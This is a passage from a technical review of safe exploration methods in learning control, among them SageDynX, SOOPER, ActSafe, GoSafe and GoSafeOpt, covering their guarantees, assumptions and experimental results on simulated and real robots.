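If safety only means staying within limits, the learner does not need to show that the system returns to a target. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, certify pairs of state and action directly. A pair is safe if the state is within the limits and every next state still possible under the model also has a safe action. The largest set of such pairs can have any shape, so the choice of v no longer restricts it.

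The SEE algorithm finds this set and measures every pair in it. It then uses a Lipschitz constant L to rule out possible next states for pairs outside the set. With fewer possibilities left, more pairs become safe, and SEE repeats the cycle until nothing changes. Ruling out every impossible state is NP-hard, so SEE uses a quicker test that misses some impossible states.

Yang and colleagues tested SEE in simulation on small grids, and it never broke a limit. In one test, the learner controlled the acceleration of an object moving along a line, and the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. With L set to 1.73 or 1.90 (a 10% overestimate), SEE found all the pairs that a learner with perfect knowledge could certify. With L set to 2.00 (a 16% overestimate), it found only about 1% of them. The result also depended on initial knowledge. When SEE started with the exact dynamics only at the target, it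 found 0.04% of the safe pairs. On a pendulum, it found about 52% with the standard settings.

SEE therefore does not need v, but it still requires a grid and deterministic dynamics and is still sensitive to L. It also assumes that the learner can start from any state it chooses, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real machine. Prajapat and colleagues avoid this last assumption by planning whole manoeuvres that end in a safe set.

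## Optimistic planning with a guaranteed return

The Lyapunov method of 2017 lets the learner start from any certified state it wants to measure. A drone that is still learning how it moves cannot do this, because reaching a particular position at a particular speed requires an accurate model of its motion. Every flight plan will be somewhat wrong, and the error may carry the drone past the state it meant to measure, or into a wall.

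Many reinforcement learning methods also rely on resets, which return the system to a starting state after each attempt. SageDynX, which Prajapat and colleagues published in 2025, learns from one continuous run. SOOPER, from 2026, needs resets and gives a weaker kind of safety guarantee, but it has run on a real car.

### Policies that are safe under every plausible model

Let the next state be f(x, a) plus noise, where f is unknown and the noise never exceeds a known size E. The learner fits a Gaussian process to each state variable. It then keeps every function f that satisfies

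|f_i(x, a) − μ_i(x, a)| ≤ β·σ_i(x, a)

for each state variable i, at every state and action, and after every model update so far. These functions are the plausible dynamics. If B limits the RKHS norm of each component and β follows the computable formula described earlier, with δ divided among the state variables, the true dynamics belong to this set with probability at least 1 − δ. New data can remove functions from the set but never add any.

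A plan is a policy for the next H steps. It is safe if it keeps the states and actions within their limits and ends in a safe set, where a backup policy can hold the system indefinitely. A policy is pessimistic if it is safe under all plausible dynamics, and optimistic if it is safe under at least one of them. If the true dynamics are plausible, every pessimistic policy is safe in reality, and every policy that is safe in reality is optimistic.

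Suppose a cart must stay within 4 metres of its starting point, and the safe set is everything within 1 metre of that point. A push of strength a moves the cart g·a metres. The true value of g is 1, but the learner knows only that it is between 0.5 and 1.5. When the cart is at position x relative to the start, the backup policy pushes with strength −x. This at least halves the cart's distance from the start, so two pushes are enough to return it to the safe set from 4 metres away.

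| What the learner knows about g | Largest pessimistic push | Largest push that is really safe | Largest optimistic push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.67 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 3.64 | 4 | 4.44 |

The learner may use only pessimistic pushes. As it learns more about g, the pessimistic and optimistic limits approach the true limit from opposite sides.

### Learning from a plan that goes wrong

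SageDynX uses optimism to choose where to go. Let w(x, a) = 2βσ(x, a) be the width of the confidence interval for the next state, measured for the state variable where it is widest. The learner looks for a policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics and that, under at least one of them, passes through a state and action where w is at least some threshold ε_d. It then runs this policy on the real system.

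The system may never reach the uncertain state, but the learner still gains information. Suppose the floor beyond 2 metres is made of a different material, and the learner wants to know how the cart moves there. If g were 1.25, a push of 1.8 would take the cart to 2.25 metres, so the learner tries it. The cart stops at 1.8 metres, short of the new floor, which shows that g is 1. The learner now knows that a push of 2.5 will reach the new floor.

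Prajapat and colleagues turn this into a proof. Suppose the model is already accurate to within ε_c at every state and action on the path that the system really takes. The planned path can then drift only a limited distance from the real one. Since w changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, the real path must pass close enough to the uncertain state for w to be large there too. If the learner sets

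ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + E)·[1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)],

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the system under its policy, this contradicts the assumption. So at least one measurement on every run has an uncertainty of ε_c or more. The information gain limits how often this can happen, and the learner eventually runs out of informative plans. Worst-case planning could not give the same assurance. If the learner demanded an informative state under all plausible dynamics, it would find fewer such plans the less it knew.

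### What the exploration guarantee requires

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves its limits, and exploration ends after a finite number of runs. By then the pessimistic set includes every policy that is actually safe by a margin of ε, provided a continuous chain of such policies connects it to one already certified.

The safe set must never shrink, and the backup policy must keep the system inside it under all plausible dynamics and any noise. The set must also be controllable, meaning that under any plausible dynamics some policy can steer the system between any two states in the set within a fixed time, without leaving it. The learner needs this because it returns to the set at one state, while the best manoeuvre may begin at another. Prajapat and colleagues suggest building the set from a Lyapunov function that works for a sample of plausible dynamics. Such a function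 shows that the system can stay in the set, but not that it can move between any two states there.

Noise limits how precise the guarantee can be. The formula for ε_d contains E, so the threshold cannot fall below a certain level, however small the learner makes ε_c. The margin ε depends on ε_d and has a similar lower limit, proportional to E.

The planning horizon H matters even more. Prajapat and colleagues note that their bounds grow exponentially with H when L is greater than 1, which means small differences between two paths can grow at each step. In the formula above, the growth factor is L + L_w, so this growth can begin when L is slightly below 1. The table gives ε_d for ε_c = 0.01, E = 0.001 and L_w = 0.1.

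| L | Threshold with 10 steps | Threshold with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 1.2 | 0.057 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 22 |

With the usual prior standard deviation of 1, w cannot exceed 2β, which is 10 when β is 5. So in the last case, no state would count as informative, and the learner would stop before learning anything. A smaller ε_c would lower the threshold, but the noise alone keeps it above 2.

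The margin ε magnifies these errors again. With 10 steps, it is about 0.45 for L = 0.8 and almost 10 for L = 1.2. The larger margin makes the guarantee useless for a drone in a room, because it covers only policies that stay almost 10 metres from every wall. The learner could reduce ε_c to compensate, but the limit on the number of runs is proportional to 1/ε_c², so that limit would also grow exponentially with the horizon.

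None of this affects the safety guarantee, which depends only on the plausible set containing the true dynamics. It is also unclear whether the exponential growth can be avoided. The lower bounds described earlier come from a problem with a single action, so they do not establish how the loss must grow with the horizon. Kakade and others proved in 2020 that the loss of reward grows only polynomially with the horizon for systems without safety limits, but under different assumptions. For linear systems, those assumptions amount to having a policy with L below 1, and in that case the bounds for SageDynX are polynomial too.

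### SageDynX and its stopping test

Like GoOSE, SageDynX explores with the task in mind. It stops as soon as it can prove that further learning would gain little.

The stopping test compares two plans. The optimistic plan has the highest reward that any plausible dynamics allow, with the freedom to choose the starting state within the safe set. If the bounds hold, no policy that is safe with margin ε can earn more. The pessimistic plan must be safe under all plausible dynamics, and the learner values it at the least it could earn. This value is the reward predicted by the mean model minus a penalty for errors in the predicted path. At step h the path can be wrong by at most

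w(x_{h−1}, a_{h−1}) + L·w(x_{h−2}, a_{h−2}) + … + L^(h−1)·w(x_0, a_0),

because an early error can grow by a factor of L at every later step. (The published formula attaches the powers of L in the reverse order, but the recursion in the proof gives this one.) Multiplying by the Lipschitz constant of the reward and adding up over all steps gives the penalty.

Suppose the optimistic plan could earn at most 100, the pessimistic plan is guaranteed to earn at least 80, and the user accepts a loss of 5. The learner keeps exploring because the gap of 20 is too large. If new data change these values to 93 and 90, it can stop, because no other plan it might find could beat the guaranteed one by more than 3. The model may still be inaccurate in some regions, as long as no better plan depends on them.

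Each round of SageDynX works as follows:

1. Solve for the optimistic and pessimistic plans. If their values are close enough, return to the safe set, move to the starting state of the pessimistic plan, and carry it out.
2. Otherwise, look for a pessimistic policy from the current state that leads to an informative state under some plausible dynamics. Among such policies, prefer one that serves the task, for instance by staying near the optimistic path.
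3. Run this policy until it has produced an informative measurement, then update the model and plan again from wherever the system is.
4. If there is no informative state within reach, go back to the safe set and search from there.

The system always has a way back to the safe set but rarely has to use it. If the learner replans before finishing a plan, the rest of the old plan remains safe because new data can only rule out dynamics that were previously plausible. Once the old plan reaches the safe set, the backup policy can extend it. Prajapat and colleagues say that step 4 is necessary for the proof but typically does not occur in practice.

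Their second theorem also assumes that the learner already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within ε_c. With probability at least 1 − δ, SageDynX then stays safe, stops after a finite number of rounds, and returns a policy whose reward is within a fixed multiple of ε of the best. The reward guarantee covers only H steps, although the safety guarantee has no time limit. In the worst case, the learner still has to explore everything.

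### Simulated drone and car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone with six state variables and unknown aerodynamic effects. The drone had to follow a moving target along a heart-shaped path without leaving a box. In another test, a simulated car with four state variables had to follow a path around a track. They compared SageDynX with a controller that never updated its model, and with a two-stage method that explored first (for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car) and then started the task. For each method, they measured the total distance from a drone or car that knew the true dynamics, averaged over 10 random seeds.

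In both tests SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much error as the other two, and Prajapat and colleagues report that it did so without compromising safety. Computing a sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop, fast enough to run in real time.

As in GoOSE's tests, the measure counts exploration as a loss, which favours SageDynX over a method that ignores the path for its first 500 or 1,000 steps.

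Prajapat and colleagues also simplified the safety check in their experiments. A computer cannot test a plan against infinitely many plausible functions, so the implementation draws a finite sample of them. To keep the guarantee, the learner should tighten its limits to allow for functions that the sample missed. The researchers skipped this step and instead adjusted the number of samples until the sample seemed to cover the possible paths well. The simulations therefore show that the planning works at practical speed, but the theorem does not cover their safety results.

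### SOOPER: a running account of cost

SOOPER replaces the controllable safe set with a cautious prior policy, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. The prior may perform poorly, but it must satisfy the safety requirement under all dynamics plausible at the start.

The requirement is weaker. Each state and action has a cost, such as 1 for a collision, and the expected total discounted cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. A cost t steps into the episode is multiplied by κ^t, where the discount factor κ is below 1.

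During an episode, the learner follows an exploratory policy and keeps an account of the cost so far. Before each action it checks whether

cost so far + κ^t·Q(x, a) < d.

Q(x, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the prior afterwards. If the sum would reach the budget, the prior takes over, and the proof assumes it stays in control until the episode ends.

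Suppose the budget is 5 and, for simplicity, κ is 1. The learner has accumulated a cost of 2, and Q for its next action is 2.5. The sum is 4.5, so it takes the action, which adds 1 to the accumulated cost, making it 3. Its next candidate action has a Q of 2.2, which would bring the total to 5.2, so it hands over to the prior instead. The previous check already allowed for this switch, because it included the cost of following the prior after the first action.

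Calculating Q exactly is intractable because the learner would need to find the worst plausible dynamics. SOOPER instead simulates the prior with the mean model and adds λ·‖σ(x, a)‖ to the cost of every step. If λ is large enough, the result is never below the worst case. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a known RKHS norm bound, known Lipschitz constants and normally distributed noise.

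Like any limit on expected harm, this one permits occasional disasters. If a crash counts as 1 unit of harm and nothing else counts, a limit of 0.1 per episode allows a 10% chance of a crash in each episode, or about 20 crashes in 200 episodes.

### Planning in a model where caution ends the episode

The exploratory policy trains entirely in the learned model, where crashes do no harm. In this model, an episode ends as soon as the running account would trigger a switch to the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that point.

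The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can collect more reward on its own. For example, it learns to prefer a route that yields a reward of 60 without triggering the prior over one that yields 20 before the prior takes over and 30 afterward, for a total of 50. The budget is no longer a separate constraint, so standard reinforcement learning software can train the policy.

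SOOPER also adds a bonus to the reward for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. This single bonus leads the learner both to seek higher rewards and to expand what is safe. As the model improves, Q falls, the prior takes over less often, and the learner can try more ambitious policies.

This combination leads to a guarantee about the reward lost during learning. Over N episodes, the total loss compared with the best policy within the budget is at most of order

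γ^(7/2)·√N,

where γ is the information gain from about N log N measurements. If γ grows slowly, the average loss per episode approaches zero. The exponent of 7/2 makes this a stricter condition than it looks. For the Matérn kernel, the best general limits on γ grow roughly as N^(d/(2ν + d)), where d is the number of state and action variables. The bound on the average loss then shrinks only if ν is greater than 3d. A car with four state variables and two controls would need ν above 18, while experimenters usually choose 3/2 or 5/2. The squared-exponential kernel satisfies the condition in any dimension.

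### Results on benchmarks and a real car

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. The user picks λ by hand. The theorem does not cover this version, so its safety depends on how well that disagreement reflects the ensemble's actual prediction error.

The main test used five simulated tasks. The researchers trained a prior policy with altered physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, then let SOOPER continue under the true physics. They ran each task with five random seeds and estimated costs from 128 trajectories at a time. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget when the researchers disturbed each action by up to 0.25, on a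 scale from −1 to 1.

Without the rule that ends simulated episodes early, the policy kept triggering the prior and did not reach the best safe performance. In a navigation task with a goal half the usual size, policies trained from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A policy that started from the prior did learn it, and learned faster with the prior as its backup than with a backup that only braked.

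The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget.

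This is the best evidence so far that a method of this kind can work outside a simulator, although it comes from one small car and one task. The car may still have hit tyres. Each collision used up the budget in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used little of it.

### ActSafe: explore first, then earn

SOOPER builds on *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that has the same kind of safety requirement and, like StageOpt, separates learning into two stages. In the first stage, the learner considers only policies whose expected cost is within the budget under the worst plausible dynamics. Among these, it ignores reward and picks the policy that would pass through the most uncertainty under the most favourable plausible dynamics. After a fixed number of episodes, it uses the resulting model to maximise reward under the same cost constraint.

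Given at least one safe policy to start from, the theorem guarantees with high probability that every episode respects the budget and that the final policy is within ε of the best reachable one. The required number of episodes n* satisfies a condition of the form

n*/(β⁴γ) ≥ constant·(H + 1)·T⁶/ε²,

where T is the length of an episode and H here counts the expansions of the set of safe policies. Twice as long an episode makes the right-hand side 64 times larger. The factor H + 1 comes from counting stage by stage, as in SafeOpt's original theorem.

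As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the mean model did incur costs, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

ActSafe was also applied to robots that navigate by camera images, using neural networks. A network with random initial weights cannot certify anything, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps with no safety requirement. After that, it broke the cost limit much less often than earlier methods. This warm-up supplied less than 5% of all the data, but on a real robot it would be the dangerous part. SOOPER's prior policy is meant to make such a warm-up unnecessary.

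### Systems with unknown random disturbances

SageDynX requires a limit on the noise, and SOOPER's theory assumes noise of constant strength. A drone flying through a patch of turbulence fits neither assumption well, because the disturbances depend on its position. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) learn the disturbances together with the rest of the motion.

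Their learner chooses among control programmes, each described by a few numbers, such as the directions in which to accelerate. It repeats each chosen programme many times to estimate where the system is likely to be at each moment, how likely it is to be in the safe region, and how likely it is to finish somewhere it can be reset. A kernel model extends these estimates to programmes the learner has not tried. The learner may use a programme only if the lower bounds on its safety and reset probabilities are high enough. It has no reward to maximise and picks the permitted programme with the most uncertain outcome.

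The safety requirement is that, at each time during a run, the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1 − α. This is weaker than requiring the system to stay there for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, a tenth of the runs could be outside the region at one moment and a different tenth at the next, until every run had left the region at some point.

The theorem also requires many repetitions. If the learner tries N programmes on a sufficiently smooth system, it has to run each one on the order of N³ times. Brogat-Motte and colleagues selected 1,000 programmes in their simulation and estimated each one's safety from 200 runs, whereas N³ would be a billion.

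The simulated vehicle moved in a square with strong random disturbances in one part and had to finish near its starting point. A stricter safety threshold restricted it to fewer programmes, as intended, but left the model without data on the rest. Over 1,000 test programmes, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 with α = 0.1 and 0.0023 with no threshold. An error of 0.70 is very large, since always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The error is probably so large because the kernel model predicts a safety probability near zero wherever it has no data. Such predictions are cautious, but they make the model informative only about programmes similar to those already tried.

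### Resets and constraints compared

The four methods differ in what they protect and in what they need before they can start.

| Method | What it limits during learning | Needs resets | Needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageDynX | Every state and action of the whole run | No | A controllable safe set and a backup policy |
| SOOPER | Expected cost of each episode | Yes | A cautious prior policy |
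| ActSafe | Expected cost of each episode | Yes | At least one safe policy |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Chance of being outside the safe region at each moment | Yes | A safe control programme that ends where a reset is possible |

A limit on every state is the strictest of these requirements. If a system incurs cost only by leaving the permitted states, one that never leaves them has zero cost and satisfies any budget, but satisfying a budget does not guarantee that a system never leaves them.

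Only SageDynX offers the right kind of guarantee for a machine that must never crash, but its evidence comes from simulations that left out part of the safety check. SOOPER has worked on hardware, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems for its approach.

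## When the best safe option cannot be reached

A learner can satisfy every guarantee described so far and still miss the best safe choice. SafeOpt's theorem guarantees only a choice that is nearly the best in the reachable set, and SageDynX's theorem covers only policies connected to its starting point by a continuous chain of safe policies. An unreachable optimum is a safe choice that is better than any in the reachable set.

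*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on tuning gas turbine controllers, gives an example with one setting, from 0 to 16, and an objective to be minimized. The settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe. SafeOpt started in the first range and found the lowest value there, about 100 at setting 7.5. It never tried setting 14, where the objective is lowest among the safe settings, at about −155.

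### Why a safe learner cannot leave the reachable set

Suppose readings are exact, and the learner knows only that the seed set is safe and that L limits the slope of f. Let R be the reachable set for exact knowledge. For any choice x outside R, f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) is then below h for every x′ in R, because otherwise x would belong to R. Now define a second function:

g(z) = the largest value of f(x′) − L·d(x′, z) over all x′ in R.

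The function g also obeys the limit L, because each term changes by at most L per unit of distance, and so does the largest of them. Inside R, g equals f, because the term with x′ = z equals f(z) and no other term can be higher when f obeys L. Outside R, every term is below h, so those points are unsafe under g.

A learner that has tried only choices in R gets the same readings whether the true function is f or g. If it steps outside R when the function is f, it also takes that step when the function is g, and the step is then unsafe. A learner that is safe for every function obeying L therefore never leaves R, even if every choice outside R is actually safe. Allowing a small failure probability δ hardly helps, because the learner then leaves R with probability at most δ. On the eight-setting device, g is −1.6 at setting 3.5, where the true value is 1.5.

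Sui and colleagues state the corresponding limit for a learner that knows f only to within ε. To prove it, we can build the second function from the ε-reachable set and lower it by ε. It is then exactly ε below f inside that set and unsafe everywhere outside it. The seed choices must be at least ε above the threshold, or they would be unsafe under the second function.

### When extra knowledge rules out the second function

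The proof assumes only that the function obeys L, but the learner may know more than that. For example, a device might have ten settings from 0 to 4.5, spaced 0.5 apart, and a threshold of 0. The true function is (x − 2)² − 1, so settings 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 are unsafe. The seed settings 0, 0.5 and 1 have the values 3, 1.25 and 0, and no valid L certifies anything beyond them. A learner that knows the function is a parabola can work out the whole function from these three readings and certify setting 4.5, where the value is 5.25, without trying anything in between.

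A Gaussian process with a kernel for quadratic functions makes this calculation automatically, so its lower bounds can show that settings beyond an unsafe gap are safe. But this requires very precise readings, because the prediction at 4.5 is 28 times the first reading, minus 63 times the second, plus 36 times the third. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05, the prediction can be wrong by 6.35, and setting 4.5 is no longer certain to be safe.

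More flexible kernels make such jumps harder. The squared-exponential kernel allows only functions so smooth that their exact values on any short interval would determine their values everywhere else. But small errors in the values on that interval lead to prediction errors that grow rapidly with distance from it.

A bound on the RKHS norm does not remove the limit if the learner certifies choices from one reading at a time. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* defines a reachable set of this kind, with the norm times a kernel distance in place of L·d. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, this distance is √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). No value of f can exceed its norm, so with a threshold of 0, a reading at one choice can certify another only if the kernel value between them is at least one half. With the stimulator's kernel, the two choices can be at most 2.35 settings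 apart. A reading that certifies a choice also certifies every choice nearer to the reading, so the learner can never certify a choice on the far side of a truly unsafe gap this way.

Crossing such a gap therefore requires a rule that combines several readings, and the engineer has to trust the rule's assumptions far from any data. Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to justify one such assumption, a bound on the RKHS norm. An error in this bound does the most harm at choices far from the data, where the readings do least to correct it.

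### Narrow passages and other causes

An unsafe gap is only one reason why expansion stops. The learner may also fail to pass through a safe but narrow stretch. If neighbouring settings are a distance s apart, it can step from x to the next setting only if

f(x) − h ≥ ε + L·s.

The safety margin at x has to cover both the measurement error ε and the largest possible fall before the next setting. On the eight-setting device, the margin shrinks to 0.3. With L = 1 and the original spacing of 0.5, the possible fall alone exceeds that margin, so more precise measurements don't help. With a spacing of 0.1, the learner can continue past this point for any ε up to 0.2.

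Narrow passages take many readings even with the best grid spacing. Suppose the margin is m throughout the passage, the noise is σ, the bounds extend two standard deviations on each side, and each reading gives information only about its own setting. The spacing that needs the fewest readings is then m/(3L), which takes 27Lσ²/m³ readings per unit of length. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 10 readings for a margin of 0.3 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.03. A kernel that shares information between neighbouring settings would reduce both figures.

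The table compares this cause with four others.

| Why expansion stops | More data | Finer grid | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route crosses unsafe choices | No help | No help | Knowledge of the function's shape, a seed on the far side, or a way to interrupt trials |
| The safe passage is too narrow | Helps if L·s is below the margin | Helps if ε is below the margin | A smaller valid L |
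| L is too high | Helps only if L·s is below the margin | Helps | A smaller valid L |
| The Lyapunov function's level sets have the wrong shape | Little help | Little help | A better Lyapunov function |
| No certified way back | Helps if a way back exists | Helps if the grid hides it | A stronger backup policy |

If a safe passage exists, the optimum can still be reached with an overestimated L by using a finer grid. The condition depends only on the product of L and the grid spacing, so an L ten times too high requires a grid ten times finer. With four parameters, that means 10,000 times as many grid points. As noted earlier, further trials cannot justify a lower L.

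An engineer can often tell a real barrier from a poor grid by looking at the edge of the certified region. With exact readings and an ever finer grid, expansion stops only where the function falls to the threshold. If it stops at settings where the function is still clearly above the threshold, the grid is probably too coarse or L too large.

For Lyapunov methods, the shape of v can matter more than the data. Suppose the true safe region is a rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit wide, centred on the target. If the level sets of v are circles, the largest one that fits covers about 8% of the rectangle. Measuring the dynamics more precisely would not enlarge it, because it already touches the rectangle's long sides. An ellipse 10 units long and 1 unit wide would cover about 79%, provided v also decreases at every step inside it.

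A return path may be missing because none exists, as in the rover's pit without a ramp, or only because the learner doesn't yet have enough measurements to identify one.

### GoSafe: interrupting a trial before it fails

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single event with a score at the end. But a robot's trial takes time, and a computer can watch the robot's state and intervene. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to try policies that the learner has not certified. The two-function argument no longer applies, because an unsafe policy does no harm if a backup policy takes over in time.

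GoSafe certifies pairs, each made up of a policy and a starting state from which that policy is safe. It has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt on the policy settings, always from the normal starting state.
2. When this finds nothing more, vary the starting state as well. This builds up a collection of states from which at least one policy is safe.
3. When that collection stops growing, start from a certified state and try an uncertified policy. If the system reaches the edge of the collection, switch to a policy that is safe from there.

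If the trial in stage 3 finishes without a switch, the new policy joins the certified set and the algorithm returns to stage 1 to explore around it. An interrupted policy could still be safe, so GoSafe may try it again once the collection of safe states has grown.

Under the usual assumptions about norms, Lipschitz constants and noise, Baumann and colleagues prove that every GoSafe trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafe also finds the global optimum to within ε if the best policy's path never touches the edge of the largest set of states the learner can certify. If the path does touch that edge, GoSafe interrupts the best policy every time.

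GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm. The algorithm tuned two gains and had to keep the angles of both arm and pole within 90 degrees. It spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. Most trials in the third stage ended with a switch to the backup policy, but the search eventually found a second safe area with a slightly better controller. The whole procedure was run several times, and the pole never fell.

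EIC, a constrained optimiser that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them, found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another. The pole fell 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second. EIC's kernel had a length scale ten times longer, which sped up its search. GoSafe avoided all falls but needed many more trials, and its final controller was only a little better than SafeOpt's.

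### GoSafeOpt: backup policies at no extra cost

The second stage of GoSafe has to search a grid of starting states. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) consider this impractical beyond about three state variables, and the algorithm in their paper *GoSafeOpt* removes the stage. If a policy is safe from the normal starting state, it is also safe from every state on the path the system then follows, since the rest of the path is the same however the system got there. Each safe trial therefore provides a backup policy for dozens of states.

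During a trial of an uncertified policy, GoSafeOpt compares the current state x with these stored states. The trial may continue if some stored state x_s, with its policy a_s, satisfies

l(a_s) ≥ L_x·(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ).

Here l(a_s) is the lower bound on the policy's safety value, such as the system's smallest distance from a wall. L_x limits how much that value can change with the starting state, and Ξ is the furthest the system can move between two measurements. If no stored state passes the test, the algorithm switches to the backup policy with the largest guaranteed margin.

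Suppose l(a_s) = 0.5, L_x = 1 and Ξ = 0.1. The trial can continue while the system is within 0.4 of the stored state. If the system is 0.38 away at one measurement and 0.46 away at the next, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup policy, which still has a margin of at least 0.04. The margin cannot be negative, because the earlier check allowed for a further movement of up to 0.1. The same reasoning shows that the system is safe between measurements.

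The optimum is reachable if two conditions hold. Some uncertified policy must stay close enough to the stored states along its whole path, and ordinary SafeOpt steps must lead from that policy to the best one. The first condition concerns the robot's movements, so a policy can satisfy it even if its settings are far from those of any certified policy. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this is common, because good policies tend to pass through similar states. The condition would fail if every certified policy moved an arm to the left of a post and the best policy moved it to the right.

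### Results on robot arms and a quadruped

Sukhija and colleagues first tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm that had to reach a target. A grid search, possible only in simulation, showed that the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting policy, while GoSafeOpt crossed to the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. On average, 100% of SafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's, which had about four unsafe trials in 4,000. Those four occurred during GoSafeOpt's ordinary SafeOpt steps, so the backup mechanism did not cause them.

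In a second simulation, the arm followed a path and the algorithm tuned four parameters. GoSafeOpt found much better settings than a particle-swarm version of SafeOpt, and neither broke a limit in 20 runs. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

In the hardware test, GoSafeOpt tuned three gains while a real arm moved past a wall. In three runs of 50 trials, it never broke the distance limit and again found a better controller than the particle-swarm method. Two of its final gains were at the top of the permitted range, 20% above the manufacturer's values. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the safe settings on the real arm formed disconnected regions, so this test is weaker evidence than the first simulation that GoSafeOpt can cross a gap between such regions.

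In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 24 state variables. They tuned six gains, first for a trot and then for a crawl, and treated the gait as a context so that data from one could help tune the other. In simulation with ten random seeds, GoSafeOpt never broke a limit, while the unconstrained GP-UCB broke one in 4.7% of its trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. GoSafeOpt's final trot was almost as good as GP-UCB's. GoSafeOpt also broke no limits in three hardware runs with 50 trials per gait, but these runs did not include SafeOpt for comparison.

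These experiments fixed β or relied on assumptions that nobody could check, so the theorems do not fully cover them. Widmer and colleagues warn that a wrong choice of the backup settings can make the global search unsafe or prevent it. In a small example with two safe regions, Sukhija and colleagues found that the balance between local and global trials also matters. Alternating one local trial with up to ten global ones left the learner at a poor optimum, because it had too few stored states to return from. Five local trials at a time worked better than ten, because the global search began sooner.

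### Harm that a backup policy cannot prevent

GoSafeOpt works only if a warning sign comes before the harm. If a pulse of electrical current starts a seizure, the damage is done before the measurement arrives, and no backup stimulation can undo it. The same is true of a harmful drug dose or a bad film recommendation. In these problems each trial is a single event, so the two-function argument applies in full.

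Slow measurements cause a similar problem. If the system in the example could move 1.0 between measurements instead of 0.1, the test would require a margin of at least 1.0 even at a stored state. The margin is only 0.5, so GoSafeOpt would interrupt every uncertified policy immediately. Noisy state measurements also make the test stricter, because the algorithm has to add the possible error to Ξ.

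Switching to a backup policy may not keep a trial safe when harm accumulates. Suppose a machine may absorb at most 10 units of heat in a trial. An uncertified policy adds 6 units before the switch, and the backup policy adds another 7. Each amount is within the limit, but the total of 13 exceeds it. Sukhija and colleagues exclude constraints on accumulated harm and require safety to depend on the worst moment of the trial. SOOPER can handle these constraints because it keeps a running total of cost, but it limits only the expected total. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that SAILR, a 2021 method, ends training episodes when the backup policy takes over, as SOOPER does.

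### Starting from several places

If trials cannot be interrupted, the simplest way across a gap is to have a seed on each side. With a single safety function, the set reachable from two seeds is the union of the sets reachable from each. An extra seed therefore helps only if it is in the same region as the optimum, or in another region that contains something better than the learner already has. Dharmaputra and colleagues point out that SafeOpt could have found the optimum at setting 14 if the seed set had included points near it.

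Suggested sources of seeds are simulations, expert knowledge and preliminary tests. Preliminary tests have no safety certificate, so they bring back the original problem of how to explore safely. In the gas turbine example, a random setting between 0 and 16 has a 16% chance of being in the second safe region and a 31% chance of being unsafe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that a poor seed set combined with cautious settings can leave the learner at the best point of a small explored region. Its remedy is to borrow data from a similar antenna.

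Data from a related task can also reveal separate safe regions. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) counts how many such regions each method explored. Its transfer methods moved between disconnected regions, while a method that used only the new task's data stayed in one. A meta-learning method, which learns a model from earlier tasks, also failed to move between regions, perhaps because it had only one earlier task to learn from.

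Transferred data provide information about the far side of the gap, but they come from a different function. If the old machine was safe at a setting where the new one is not, a model that assumes the two are closely related may certify that setting anyway. Simulators carry the same risk. In the pendulum example, the calculated region was too large because the model was wrong.

### Accepting some unsafe trials

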